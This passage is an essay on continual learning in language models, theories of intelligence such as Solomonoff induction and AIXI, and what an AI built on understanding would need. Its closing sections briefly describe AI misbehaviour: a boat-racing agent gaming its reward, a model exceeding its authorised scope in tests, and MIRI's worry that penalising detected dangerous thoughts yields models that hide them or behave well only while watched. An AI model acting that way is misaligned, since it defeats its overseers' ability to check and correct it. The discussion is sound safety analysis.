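Byrnes answers that the model's notes are just more text in its input. The textbooks already contain clear explanations, and the model has to make sense of its notes in one pass, as it does with the textbooks. If a student could send her notes back to herself before the course, her earlier self would still need weeks of study to use them.

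Writing out its reasoning helps a model with some unfamiliar questions, as it did when Abreu and colleagues' model had to combine facts from different experts. But that model had already learned the relations involved, such as where someone was born. For new concepts, one critic suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another when one didn't help. Byrnes doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors to a model in a single pass. Neither has direct evidence. Each written token also carries little information, since choosing one from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind that choice consist of thousands of numbers.

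The same critic argued that stored activations can act like new weights. As a model reads, it stores some of each token's activations at every layer for use in processing later tokens. When the model processes the next token, these stored numbers act much like weights, because both are fixed and both affect how the network processes that token. A long enough input might therefore change the model's behaviour as thoroughly as training would.

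Byrnes replies that information moves only upwards through the layers. At layer 10, the network can use what its lower layers computed about earlier tokens, but not what layer 80 computed about them. Results from the later layers reach the early ones only if the network writes them down, which brings back the problem with notes. The critic agrees with this description but still thinks notes might be enough.

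A different architecture could remove the restriction, either by feeding the final activations back into the first layer or by carrying a very large running state from token to token. Byrnes grants that such a state could in principle imitate another learner's changing weights, but he doubts that training would find this solution and thinks it would run many orders of magnitude more slowly than the learner it imitated. One reader reported that a network of this type learned to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It was trained on runs of 50 choices and kept learning sensibly up to the hundredth. The result rules out a blanket claim that networks can't imitate learners, but the rule needs only an average and a count for each machine, so the result is little evidence about learners that build new concepts.

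Another reply is that the model could be retrained continually. It could learn something from its input, write exercises and explanations based on it, and then train on them. Byrnes agrees that this loop would count as continual learning, because the weights change. But he says the learning would then come from the retraining code, not from anything the model had acquired by imitation. He also doubts that a closed group of models could invent useful concepts and train themselves on them. When a reader mentioned a promising new system for mathematics, Byrnes pointed out that it relied on a program to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one.

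On this reply, imitation alone isn't enough, but the argument has much less practical force. A company that wants a product that keeps learning needs the retraining to work, but it has no reason to care whether the ability to learn comes from the model or from the code around it.

### Training on a record of learning

The most direct attempt to copy a learner is algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many tasks and recorded each run from start to finish. They then trained a network to predict the next action from a stretch of this history long enough to include many attempts. Because the recorded learner kept improving, the network could predict accurately only by choosing slightly better actions than those it had just seen. On new tasks, the network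 improved from one attempt to the next with its weights fixed, and it needed less data than the original learner.

Byrnes thinks that treating this as a counterexample to his view confuses two possible explanations. The network may have learned how to learn, or it may have learned what solutions to this type of task look like and then only had to find the one that fitted. Someone who has watched a hundred people open the same model of safe will open the next one quickly, without having learned how to crack safes in general. Either explanation could account for the network improving faster than the original learner.

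Byrnes proposes a better test: stop the recordings while the original learner is still mediocre, and see whether the imitator overtakes it. He found no example of an imitator doing so in the papers he read from this field. A reader who had offered one of those papers as a counterexample withdrew the claim after looking at its graph again.

The method also has practical problems. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that collecting enough learning histories can require training thousands of learners, and that the network's ability to adapt can fade as its own training continues. Ordinary text is an even less promising source of these histories. People publish a finished proof or essay but seldom a full record of the months of confusion before it, so a language model has few complete examples of the learning process to copy.

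### Writing documents into the weights

Retraining a model on every new document would be slow and expensive. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network that reads a document once and produces a change to the model's weights in less than a second. For each layer that it modifies, the change has the form

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

where *W* is the original table of weights, *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables, and *α* sets the size of the change. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, *B* and *A* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

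The researchers tested this by hiding a four-digit number in a long stretch of irrelevant text. The model could read at most about 8,000 tokens at once. After the second network had converted the text into a weight change, the model recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the second network had trained on texts of no more than 256 tokens. On SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions, the changed model achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its input.

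The weights changed and the knowledge outlasted the input, so *Doc-to-LoRA* removes one obstacle to lasting memory. But its training objective limits what it can teach. For a document *c*, a question *x* and an answer *y*, training minimises the divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(y \mid x, c)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta + \Delta(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where *θ* stands for the original weights and Δ(*c*) for the change. The divergence is zero when the model answers without the document exactly as it would have answered with it. If the model in the thought experiment can't understand linear algebra with the textbook in its input, a perfect version of this method would reproduce the same failure. Byrnes doesn't count it as real continual learning, and on this point he seems right. *SHINE*, which also turns text into weight changes in a single pass, is another recent version of the idea.

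Other methods update the weights by gradient descent while the model processes its input. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes one called TTT-E2E, which splits a long input into chunks and trains part of the last quarter of the network to predict each chunk. It was slightly more accurate than a conventional model on long inputs, but worse at recovering a short piece of text hidden in them. This kind of memory seems to keep the gist of a text better than its exact details, so the model would need another way to store facts.

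### Continual learning in late 2026

Most deployed systems use simpler methods. Chat products keep written notes about their users, and programming assistants read files of instructions and lessons from earlier sessions. Some models are also retrained on experience. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has updated its Composer model as often as every five hours by reinforcement learning on users' sessions. This is a working version of the retraining loop, but it improves the model at a job it already does, which falls far short of inventing a field.

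Researchers long thought that the main obstacle was catastrophic interference, in which training a network on a new task ruins its performance on old ones. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale has greatly reduced this problem. Larger models forget less, especially after pretraining, and the usual sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning couldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. Careless updates can still damage a model's existing abilities, which is one reason companies are slow to retrain deployed models on everything the models encounter in use.

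According to the essay, models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts will learn another one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Models can often learn a new task from their input, but nobody has a general method for carrying that knowledge over to later tasks. Byrnes says models lack something similar and is confident that fixed weights are the reason, which the essay treats as less certain.

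Opinions differ on how soon this will change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through weight changes may be closer than most people assume. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don’t learn and what to do about it*, think AI needs a new architecture that combines learning by observation with learning by action and switches between them as needed, an approach similar to that of the children at the blicket detector. Continual learning would also create a safety problem. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for testing and aligning models assume a fixed version, and a model that kept learning after release would no longer be the one its developers had tested.

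*What are the real problems of continual learning?* leaves open whether notes, retrieval and periodic retraining will be enough once they are efficient and work well together. The alternative is that it may be a mistake to separate what a model holds in its input so sharply from what it stores in its weights. Brains also have several memory systems, but they overlap in time, and changes in the connections between neurons can last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime.

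## Whether there is a theory of intelligence to find

Developers have no theory to predict whether notes and retraining can replace human learning, so they are finding out by trial and error. Davis wanted such a theory. People who disagree about whether one exists often have different things in mind, so this section starts with what the theory would explain.

### What the theory would describe

The neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), distinguished three levels for explaining a machine that processes information. Take one of his examples, a cash register. At the level of the task, it adds prices, and addition is the right operation because the total shouldn't depend on the order of the goods. At the level of the method, it represents numbers, for example as decimal or binary digits, and follows a procedure to add them. At the level of the physical machinery, it has cogs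 or transistors. Marr thought that studying only neurons would never explain vision, just as studying only feathers would never explain flight.

In a machine that learns, the learning rule is also distinct from what the machine learns. Olmo 3's pretraining rule fits on a page, but what the model learned is stored in 32 billion weights. Someone could understand the rule perfectly without knowing anything about what the model learned.

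The human genome is also much smaller than the brain it helps build. It has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or about 775 megabytes for the whole body. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, too many for the genome to specify one by one. Whatever rule builds a mind is therefore much smaller than the mind, although 775 megabytes is enough for a very complicated rule.

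### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

The best existing candidate for a general theory is at the level of the task. In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff asked how to predict the next digit of a sequence without knowing anything about its source. His answer gives every possible sequence *x* of zeros and ones a prior weight:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

*U* is a fixed general-purpose computer, and the sum covers every program *p* that makes it print something beginning with *x*. The program's length in bits, $\ell(p)$, includes only the bits that the computer reads before it finishes printing *x*, which prevents double counting. Coin tosses would produce a given 10-bit program with probability $2^{-10}$, so *M*(*x*) is the chance that a random program prints something beginning with *x*. Short programs contribute most to the sum, which gives a precise form to the old advice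 to prefer simple explanations.

The weights of the possible continuations determine the prediction. Suppose the sequence is 010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever, and the other is 15 bits long and switches to printing only 1s after the sixth digit. The shorter program has $2^5 = 32$ times the weight of the longer one, so the next digit is 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97%. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program no longer fits.

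If a program of *k* bits produces the sequence, its weight is part of the sum, so *M*(*x*) is at least $2^{-k}$ however long *x* becomes. The predictor's total loss is minus the logarithm of *M*(*x*), so it never exceeds *k* bits. For a 1,000-bit program, the average loss over a million digits is at most 0.001 bits per digit. A similar result holds for random sources whose probabilities a program can calculate. The choice of *U* affects the program lengths, but by at most a fixed amount between any two computers.

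No program can carry out this method. If one could, a slightly longer program could run it, check which digit it rated less probable, and print that digit every time. The predictor would have given each digit a probability of at most one half, so it would lose at least one bit per digit, and its total loss would grow without limit. But a fixed program printed this sequence, so the ideal predictor's total loss can't exceed that program's length, which is a contradiction. The practical obstacle is that some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of *M*(*x*), but nobody can tell how far it still is from the true value.

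Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, concluded in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a description of up to *n* bits must be roughly *n* bits long or more. This is because the same trick defeats every real predictor, using a program barely longer than the predictor. A short learning rule therefore can't work in every possible world, though it can still work in ours if it suits the regularities ours has.

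### From prediction to action

Around 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory to an agent that acts. He called it AIXI. At each step *t* it chooses

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left(r_t + \cdots + r_m\right) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_t$ is an action, $e_t$ is what the agent then perceives, $r_t$ is the reward included in that perception, and *m* is the last step. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The final sum weights every program *q* that would produce the perceptions in response to the actions. The brackets contain the total reward from now on. In the alternating sums and maximums, each sum averages over what might happen and each maximum chooses the best action.

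Exploration follows from this without a separate rule. Suppose one lever always pays 0.3. Another has a 20% chance of always paying 1, and otherwise never pays. With one pull left, the known lever is better, because the other pays only 0.2 on average. With ten pulls left, always using the known lever earns 3. Trying the other once and then keeping whichever is better earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 × 0.3 = 4.16 on average.

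AIXI defines a task but doesn't give a practical way to do it. Perfect chess can similarly be defined as choosing the move that leads to the best result against perfect play. Nobody can run that procedure, and people who knew the definition still needed decades to build a strong chess program. AIXI also assumes unlimited computing power and treats the agent as separate from its environment. Later researchers have tried to relax both assumptions.

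### What people have learned since the 1960s

Davis's claim that nobody knows anything important that Solomonoff didn't know is too strong. Solomonoff's theory ignores computing time, and since 1971 a large branch of mathematics has studied which problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. Another branch studies how much data a learner needs. Suppose a learner has *N* candidate rules, one of them correct, and keeps any rule that fits all its examples. To be right on at least $1-\epsilon$ of new cases, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

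$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln N + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. With $2^{1000}$ candidates and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.01, that is about 70,000. This is a guarantee about a learner that someone could build, at least when it can search its candidates efficiently.

People have also learned how to work out which parts of a system to change. Researchers once tried to evolve programs by changing them at random and keeping the improvements. The attempts mostly failed because nobody could tell which part of a program had caused an error. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, solves this problem for neural networks by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. For a network with 32 billion weights, testing them one at a time would take 32 billion runs, while backpropagation takes about as much computation as three.

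None of this fully explains why today's networks work. The classical theory gave good reasons to expect a network with more weights than training examples to memorise the examples and fail on new cases, but such networks often do well. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, singular learning theory, a later attempt to explain how networks generalise, is rigorous for one idealised kind of learning, but real networks are too finite and have too many dimensions for its results to apply directly.

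Davis has a stronger case for a narrower claim, that nobody has found a principle from which an engineer could work out what a mind must contain. Backpropagation, the best of these discoveries, concerns how to fit a model.

### Chomsky and Norvig on statistical success

Researchers were already arguing about whether that gap matters before large language models existed. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised researchers who counted a statistical model as a success when it approximated unanalysed data. In an interview with *The Atlantic* the next year, he imagined replacing a physics department with a computer that analysed endless video of the view from a window. The computer might predict what would happen outside better than any physicist could, but he thought we would learn nothing from it about the laws of nature.

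Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011) that nearly every working system for speech recognition, translation and search used statistics. He also attacked Chomsky's best-known argument against statistical models. Chomsky had written in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order aren't, but that no statistical model could tell the two apart because neither had ever appeared in English. Fernando Pereira later trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it rated the grammatical version about 200,000 times more probable.

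Norvig's deeper objection is that language doesn't have the simple structure Chomsky was looking for. In one of Chomsky's theories, each language has a switch that determines whether speakers may leave out the subject of a sentence. The switch for English is set to "no", but English speakers often say "Can't complain". Norvig concluded that a language is the product of many historical accidents, and that a model with many probabilities describes it better than a few switches do.

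Much of this disagreement is about which kind of understanding to want. Chomsky wanted people to understand language, while Norvig's best examples were of machines that could use it. A system can succeed even if its builders can't explain why, so its success doesn't resolve Chomsky's complaint. But Norvig is right that a simple explanation has to fit the facts, and that some subjects may not have one.

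In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors also claimed in *The New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily, and so reveal nothing about human language. Kallini and colleagues tested the first part of this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small GPT-2 models on English and on versions of it scrambled according to unnatural rules. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently. This is evidence against that part of the claim, though a small network needn't learn English more easily for the same reason a child does.

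### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a more general conclusion from the history of AI in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helps at first and satisfies them, but progress then stalls. Eventually a general method that can use more computing power, through search or learning, overtakes the program.

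In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat those that relied on human ideas about strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that relied on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. The same happened in Go and computer vision. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover those contents.

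The lesson is a generalisation from a few famous cases, and the winning methods still used some human knowledge. The networks that took over computer vision, for example, had a built-in assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. The lesson also discourages only some theories of intelligence, those about what an intelligent system should know. It makes a theory of learning more valuable, because people still have to design how a system learns.

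### The argument that minds don't compress

A comment on Davis's March 2026 post, *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, argues on similar grounds that the theory Davis wants doesn't exist. The commenter is tired of hearing that AI would be safer and clearer if people had only done the older kind of research better.

The argument starts from the premise that the world contains a vast amount of detail that no short law supplies. Even if the laws of physics fit on a page, predicting what they lead to would also require a description of the universe's starting state, which would be enormous. The commenter's example is a robot sent downstairs for a jug of milk. Perfect rules for solving the problem in symbols wouldn't help until the robot had turned its camera images, which vary endlessly, into symbols for a fridge, a door and a jug.

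The next premise is that a system able to handle all this needs a large model, because it has to hold a great many facts, habits and exceptions. The commenter claims that this content can't be compressed into anything a person could read. Old expert systems, which stored a human specialist's decisions as a long series of branching questions, already had this problem. Anyone could see what such a system did in each case, but the only explanation of why it did so was another list of cases. If all this is right, the only clean description of an intelligent system is the rule that trained it: choose an architecture, set it to predict, and follow the gradient.

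The commenter illustrates the argument with two programs for producing documents. The commenter roughly guesses that TeX, which mathematicians use to typeset papers, has between 15,000 and 150,000 lines of code. Microsoft Windows and Office together have about 400 million. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, blames this kind of bulk on bad engineering. The commenter used to agree but now thinks TeX is small because its users have to learn its rules. Word's users refuse to learn rules. They put a spreadsheet in the middle of a paragraph and expect it to work, so the developers have to provide for almost anything someone might do with a sheet of paper. In this argument, an AI is in the same position as Word because it can't make the world follow a simple set of rules.

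The commenter adds that 400 million is also about the number of weights in a small GPT-2 model and doubts that this is an accident. The match is probably a coincidence. In a quotation on HN Theater, a site that collects forum comments about talks, Kay puts Windows at 120 million lines. GPT-2 came in sizes from about 120 million to 1.5 billion weights, so either figure would have been close to the size of one of the models.

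The rest of the comparison has some support from people who built such software. *Complexity and Strategy in Microsoft Office* (2017) quotes Terry Crowley, who led Office development, on the work needed to add the same features to Word and to PowerPoint. Word's team gave estimates many times higher, and PowerPoint's better-organised code explained only some of the difference. Crowley also describes a preview mode in FrontPage, an older Microsoft program for making web pages. Every later feature took more work because the developers had to decide how it should behave in that mode. A program with 100 features has 4,950 pairs that might interfere with each other, and good engineering can reduce the work of handling them but not eliminate it.

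### Reusable parts

One reader replied that people could build Word only because it consists largely of simple parts used again and again, such as parsers, which work out the structure of a piece of text. The messy details are mostly local, so an engineer who wants to change something needs to know the general plan and the details nearby, and can ignore the millions of other lines. Bernstein (2020), a cryptographer, makes a compatible point about using Word. He writes that Word has abstractions but its interface pushes people towards working without them, while LaTeX, which is built on TeX, keeps them visible.

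This reply weakens the comparison, because Word is a huge program that people understand well enough to repair. But the same reader concedes that nobody can write a language model by hand or explain an arbitrary part of one. The question is whether trained networks also contain simple reusable parts that researchers haven't yet found.

Another reader mentioned a case in which they do. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), found that several models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6. In an idealised version of what they found, day *k* is at the angle

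$$\theta_k = \frac{360^\circ}{7} \times k$$

so neighbouring days are about 51.4° apart. Tuesday is day 1, at 51.4°, which puts it at the point (0.623, 0.782) on a circle of radius 1. To add four days, rotate that point by 4 × 51.4° = 205.7°:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.901 & 0.434 \\ -0.434 & -0.901 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.623 \\ 0.782 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.223 \\ -0.975 \end{pmatrix}$$

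The new point is at 257.1°, which is day 5, Saturday. Sums that run past the end of the week need no special treatment. Four days after Friday is 411.4°, the same direction as 51.4°, which is Tuesday. One rotation rule replaces a 49-entry table that adds zero to six days to each day of the week.

Engels and colleagues also changed the circular part of the activations in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and this changed the models' answers as expected from the circle. The older GPT-2 also has a circle but gets most such sums wrong, so a neat representation doesn't guarantee that a model can use it.

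The example refutes the idea that a network contains only special cases, but it doesn't show that most of the network has a clean structure. Researchers are most likely to find clean structure where the subject itself is simple, and the days of the week are just seven items in a fixed cycle. The reader who raised the example called the rest of GPT-2 a "huge murky mess". The commenter accepted that people can understand individual phenomena in a network but denied that this would produce a simple account of the whole.

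### Where the argument goes too far

The weakest premise is that the content doesn't compress. The commenter suggests that a network's organising principle might need at least 500 million numbers to express. That could be true, but nobody is likely to prove it. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any consistent system of axioms has a limit beyond which it can't prove that a particular string of digits has no shorter description. For ordinary mathematics, that limit is tiny compared with a trained network. The claim remains a guess that someone could refute by finding a shorter description.

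Some trained networks are more complicated than the things they model. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network implied a different law of gravity for each sample of solar systems, and only one of Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks had an orderly internal structure. Part of a large model's complexity may therefore come from how people trained it, and a better method might reduce that part. We don't know how large it is, and better training would not reduce the number of rivers, surnames and irregular verbs there are to learn.

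The conclusion also leaves out everything between the training rule and a full account of the content. A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, and no short description gives all their positions. Yet its pressure can be calculated from just the temperature, volume and amount of gas. A system can therefore have a compact theory of its coarser properties even if its details can't be compressed. For a neural network, those properties might be how fast it learns, which regularities it picks up first, or what kinds of internal structure it tends to form.

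The commenter's account of the brain is a theory of this intermediate kind. It describes fairly general networks that have different objectives, are connected according to a definite plan, and are each trained on the output of others. The details are speculative, but if an account like this were correct, it would be far more informative than "follow the gradient".

### What kind of theory is left

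The argument does not rule out a definition of the task, which Solomonoff and Hutter have already given. It does not rule out a theory of learning either, and the commenter's conclusion makes that the most important kind of theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such a theory is beginning to emerge, under the name "learning mechanics", and offers five lines of evidence. Its open problems range from predicting how performance grows with scale to eliminating the settings that developers now choose by experiment, such as the learning rates that the Olmo team had to try side by side. Solving these problems would give builders some of the understanding they lack, even if they never read most of the weights.

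Theories of content can hold for individual structures, such as the circle of weekdays. *The Story So Far*, a guide to the methods that search networks for such structures, describes researchers giving up hope that a single technique would explain everything. They may end up with something like biology, which has a few powerful general principles and very many particular mechanisms.

Davis's wish for engineers who understand every part of the brain goes further than any of these. If the argument about detail is even roughly right, that knowledge couldn't fit in a short text, though it might fit in a long one. An AI could combine a compact theory of how to learn and reason with an enormous store of knowledge, organised so that people could inspect any part of it, much as engineers can open any file in Word's code without having read the others. The incompressibility argument doesn't rule this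 out, because it is about how much a mind knows, and a large body of knowledge can still be well organised.

The choice of theory also affects what builders could promise about safety. The commenter doubts that anyone will ever predict an AI as precisely as engineers predict a rocket's position at each moment, and expects guarantees only that training will end somewhere in a general region. Another reader found this alarming because it would mean handing control to machines smarter than people without ever understanding them well enough to feel safe. A law that describes most training runs may still fail to predict the one behaviour that causes harm, just as engineers can use the gas law to calculate the pressure in a tank but not where the tank will crack.

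## What an AI built on understanding would have to provide

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had solved the problem of AI's hidden reasoning. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, researchers at the leading laboratories rejected the claim, and a partner at the firm later conceded that it wasn't true. The article is on the website Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares run to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

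Understanding is easy to claim, so Davis's hope needs requirements that tests could show a theory or system fails to meet. Five requirements cover most of what people want from a successor built on understanding. Its builders should be able to predict its abilities, name its parts, limit its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and write and check its goals. They should also be able to do this without giving up much performance.

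### Predicting abilities before training

Developers can predict a large model's loss well by training several small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending it. Predicting what the model will be able to do is harder. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks rises predictably with the training budget. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined models from earlier studies and found that, more often than not, scores followed no predictable law. On some tasks they jumped suddenly, went down as well as up, or showed no trend. These findings can both be right, since a law that holds for a few popular benchmarks may not hold for other tasks.

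*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) did better by training a neural network to make the forecasts. The network takes a model's accuracy so far, along with its losses on individual tokens, and predicts its later accuracy. Over 66 tasks the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. But this method needs results from the early part of the run, and it adds a second network that nobody can explain. The average error would also be 1.99 points if one task, possibly the dangerous one, were off by 66 points and the other 65 by one point each.

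To test the theory fairly, the builders would publish forecasts of the AI's scores, with margins of error, before training starts. Outsiders would choose the tasks, including some on which every smaller model scores zero. The theory fails if the results fall outside the margins more often than the builders said they would, or if extending a simple curve predicts the results just as well.

### Naming the parts

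Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, as their standard for understanding an AI. Its engineers could explain fully what every number in it meant and predict with some confidence what changing it would do. On If Anyone Builds It, they estimate that research on trained networks has reached less than a thousandth of that level of understanding, but admit that they didn't calculate the figure.

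Researchers at the laboratory Transluce studied a Llama model that wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Some of the most active parts of the network had previously responded to dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly. This tested their explanation that those parts contributed to the mistake, because the answer might not have changed. But the test covered only one mistake, and knowing that a part responds to dates doesn't mean knowing everything it does.

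Developers can make networks easier to analyze by forcing most of the weights to be zero during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) looked for the smallest group of parts that could do each of a set of simple tasks on its own. These groups were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and removing them severely damaged performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

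To test a claim of this kind, an outsider should pick a part of the system at random. The builders write down what the part does and what will happen if someone alters it, and then the outsider alters it to check their prediction. The choice should be random because researchers tend to publish the parts they managed to explain.

### Limiting behaviour in unfamiliar situations

A chess program that chooses from a correct list of legal moves will never play an illegal one, even in a position nobody has seen before. Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was almost always legal in the positions tested, but that doesn't guarantee a legal move in other positions. The builders of an AI based on understanding would need to guarantee more important things, such as that the system will never use a password it wasn't given.

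Ordinary testing can't establish this. If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the system fails less than about once in 3,300 uses. A system that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 300 times a day. This limit also assumes that the tests resemble later use, which we can't assume for unfamiliar situations.

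A theory that supplies such limits also has to specify where it stops applying. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, also on If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. An engineer's account of it makes precise predictions as long as the gears mesh, but it doesn't cover worn teeth. The builders of an AI would likewise state their conditions and their limit, and pay people to look for exceptions. A single exception within the conditions would refute the claim. For the limit to be useful, the conditions must also cover the situations the system will meet in use.

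### Writing and checking goals

A chess program's goal is a few lines of code. If someone changed those lines to reward losing, the program would use all its skill to lose. Anthropic also writes down what it wants from Claude, but it uses that document to train Claude, and nobody can read the resulting goals from the weights.

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that current methods have a basic defect, because developers can reward behaviour but have no way to put a particular goal inside a model or confirm that it is there. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The paper compares this defect to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people acquired a set of separate desires, including a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led them to good food until junk food was invented.

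One team could test a successor by giving it a goal and asking a second team to identify that goal by inspecting the system. They would then change the goal and check that the behaviour changes to match, including in new situations.

Giving people a place to write an AI's goals doesn't ensure that they write good ones. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which programs learned to steer boats in a racing game. The programs got points for hitting targets along the course, so they drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The researchers knew exactly what the reward was, but it was the wrong one.

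### Matching performance at a bearable cost

Companies can build powerful AI without meeting any of these requirements. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, on If Anyone Builds It, points out that gradient descent doesn't require its users to understand intelligence, and that evolution produced human minds without any understanding of intelligence. Few customers would therefore buy an understandable system that performs much worse than its rivals.

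The test should compare the two kinds of system on the same tasks with the same total budget, including the time experts spend writing and checking the understandable one. People should agree beforehand on how large a gap they will accept. A power company might pay twice as much for firm limits on behaviour, while a company selling a chatbot probably wouldn't.

### Three grades of success

A theory can be useful without meeting all five requirements. The least ambitious success would be a theory of training that explains how a network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule lead to its properties. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that the main obstacle is complexity, since researchers can observe the whole process, down to every weight at every step. A mature theory of this kind would help builders predict abilities and reduce trial and error. But it would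 describe broad statistics and aim to predict the average case accurately, not to set strict limits on the worst case. It wouldn't identify a particular model's parts or locate its goals.

A theory of what a trained system has learned would name the system's parts. It could also let builders check the system's goals and, if it covered enough of the network, limit its behaviour. It wouldn't predict abilities before training, because there would be no model to examine yet. Being able to read a goal also wouldn't necessarily let anyone change it. MIRI adds that a network has no separate part for bad behaviour, because the persistence that could make an AI dangerous also makes it useful. Developers who penalise every dangerous thought they detect may end up with a model whose dangerous thoughts are harder to detect.

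The most ambitious success would be to design an AI without copying people, as Deep Blue's engineers came close to doing in chess. A general system designed this way could have named parts, firm limits and a place for goals from the start, but nobody knows whether it could compete on cost. Leaving out human data isn't enough to produce such a system. AlphaZero learned without human games, but its network still came from training, so its builders couldn't name its parts as Deep Blue's builders could. A designed system that learned most of its knowledge for itself would have the same problem.

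Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI built on understanding is possible in principle. If Anyone Builds It argues that the brains that evolved while people were chipping stone axes later invented nuclear reactors, so intelligence must have some general structure that people could learn. They concede that ChatGPT may never have a short, complete explanation. The reactor example is good evidence for a general way of learning, but weaker evidence that, contrary to the incompressibility argument, the knowledge a mind acquires could be simple.

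### Why safety might depend on it

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares language models to tomato plants, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares base their warning on the same idea. In their book, as quoted by Lawfare, they describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted" and say that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like the present understanding of AI.

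The argument that safety requires builders' understanding has four steps:

1. Training rewards good behaviour in the situations that training covers.
2. Many different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in those situations and different behaviour elsewhere.
3. A very capable system will meet situations that nobody could reproduce in a test, such as having real power, and some mistakes there would be permanent.
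4. Good behaviour in tests therefore isn't enough. Somebody has to know which mechanism the system contains.

The taxi networks are an example of the second step. Developers still rely on tests to find faults. In September 2026, for example, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

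People disagree most about the third step. A company that gives its systems more responsibility gradually can find many failures while they are still easy to fix. MIRI replies that some problems won't appear until a system is already dangerous. It compares testing such a system to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power. The prediction that everyone will die depends heavily on how much warning developers will get, which is an open question. The case for understanding depends much less on this, because even a small chance of a permanent mistake is a good reason to want more than test results.

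Davis makes a version of this argument about values in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*. He accepts that Claude can reason well about morality in words, but worries that this reasoning may stop controlling what the model does as developers add new abilities by reinforcement learning.

### Why it might not

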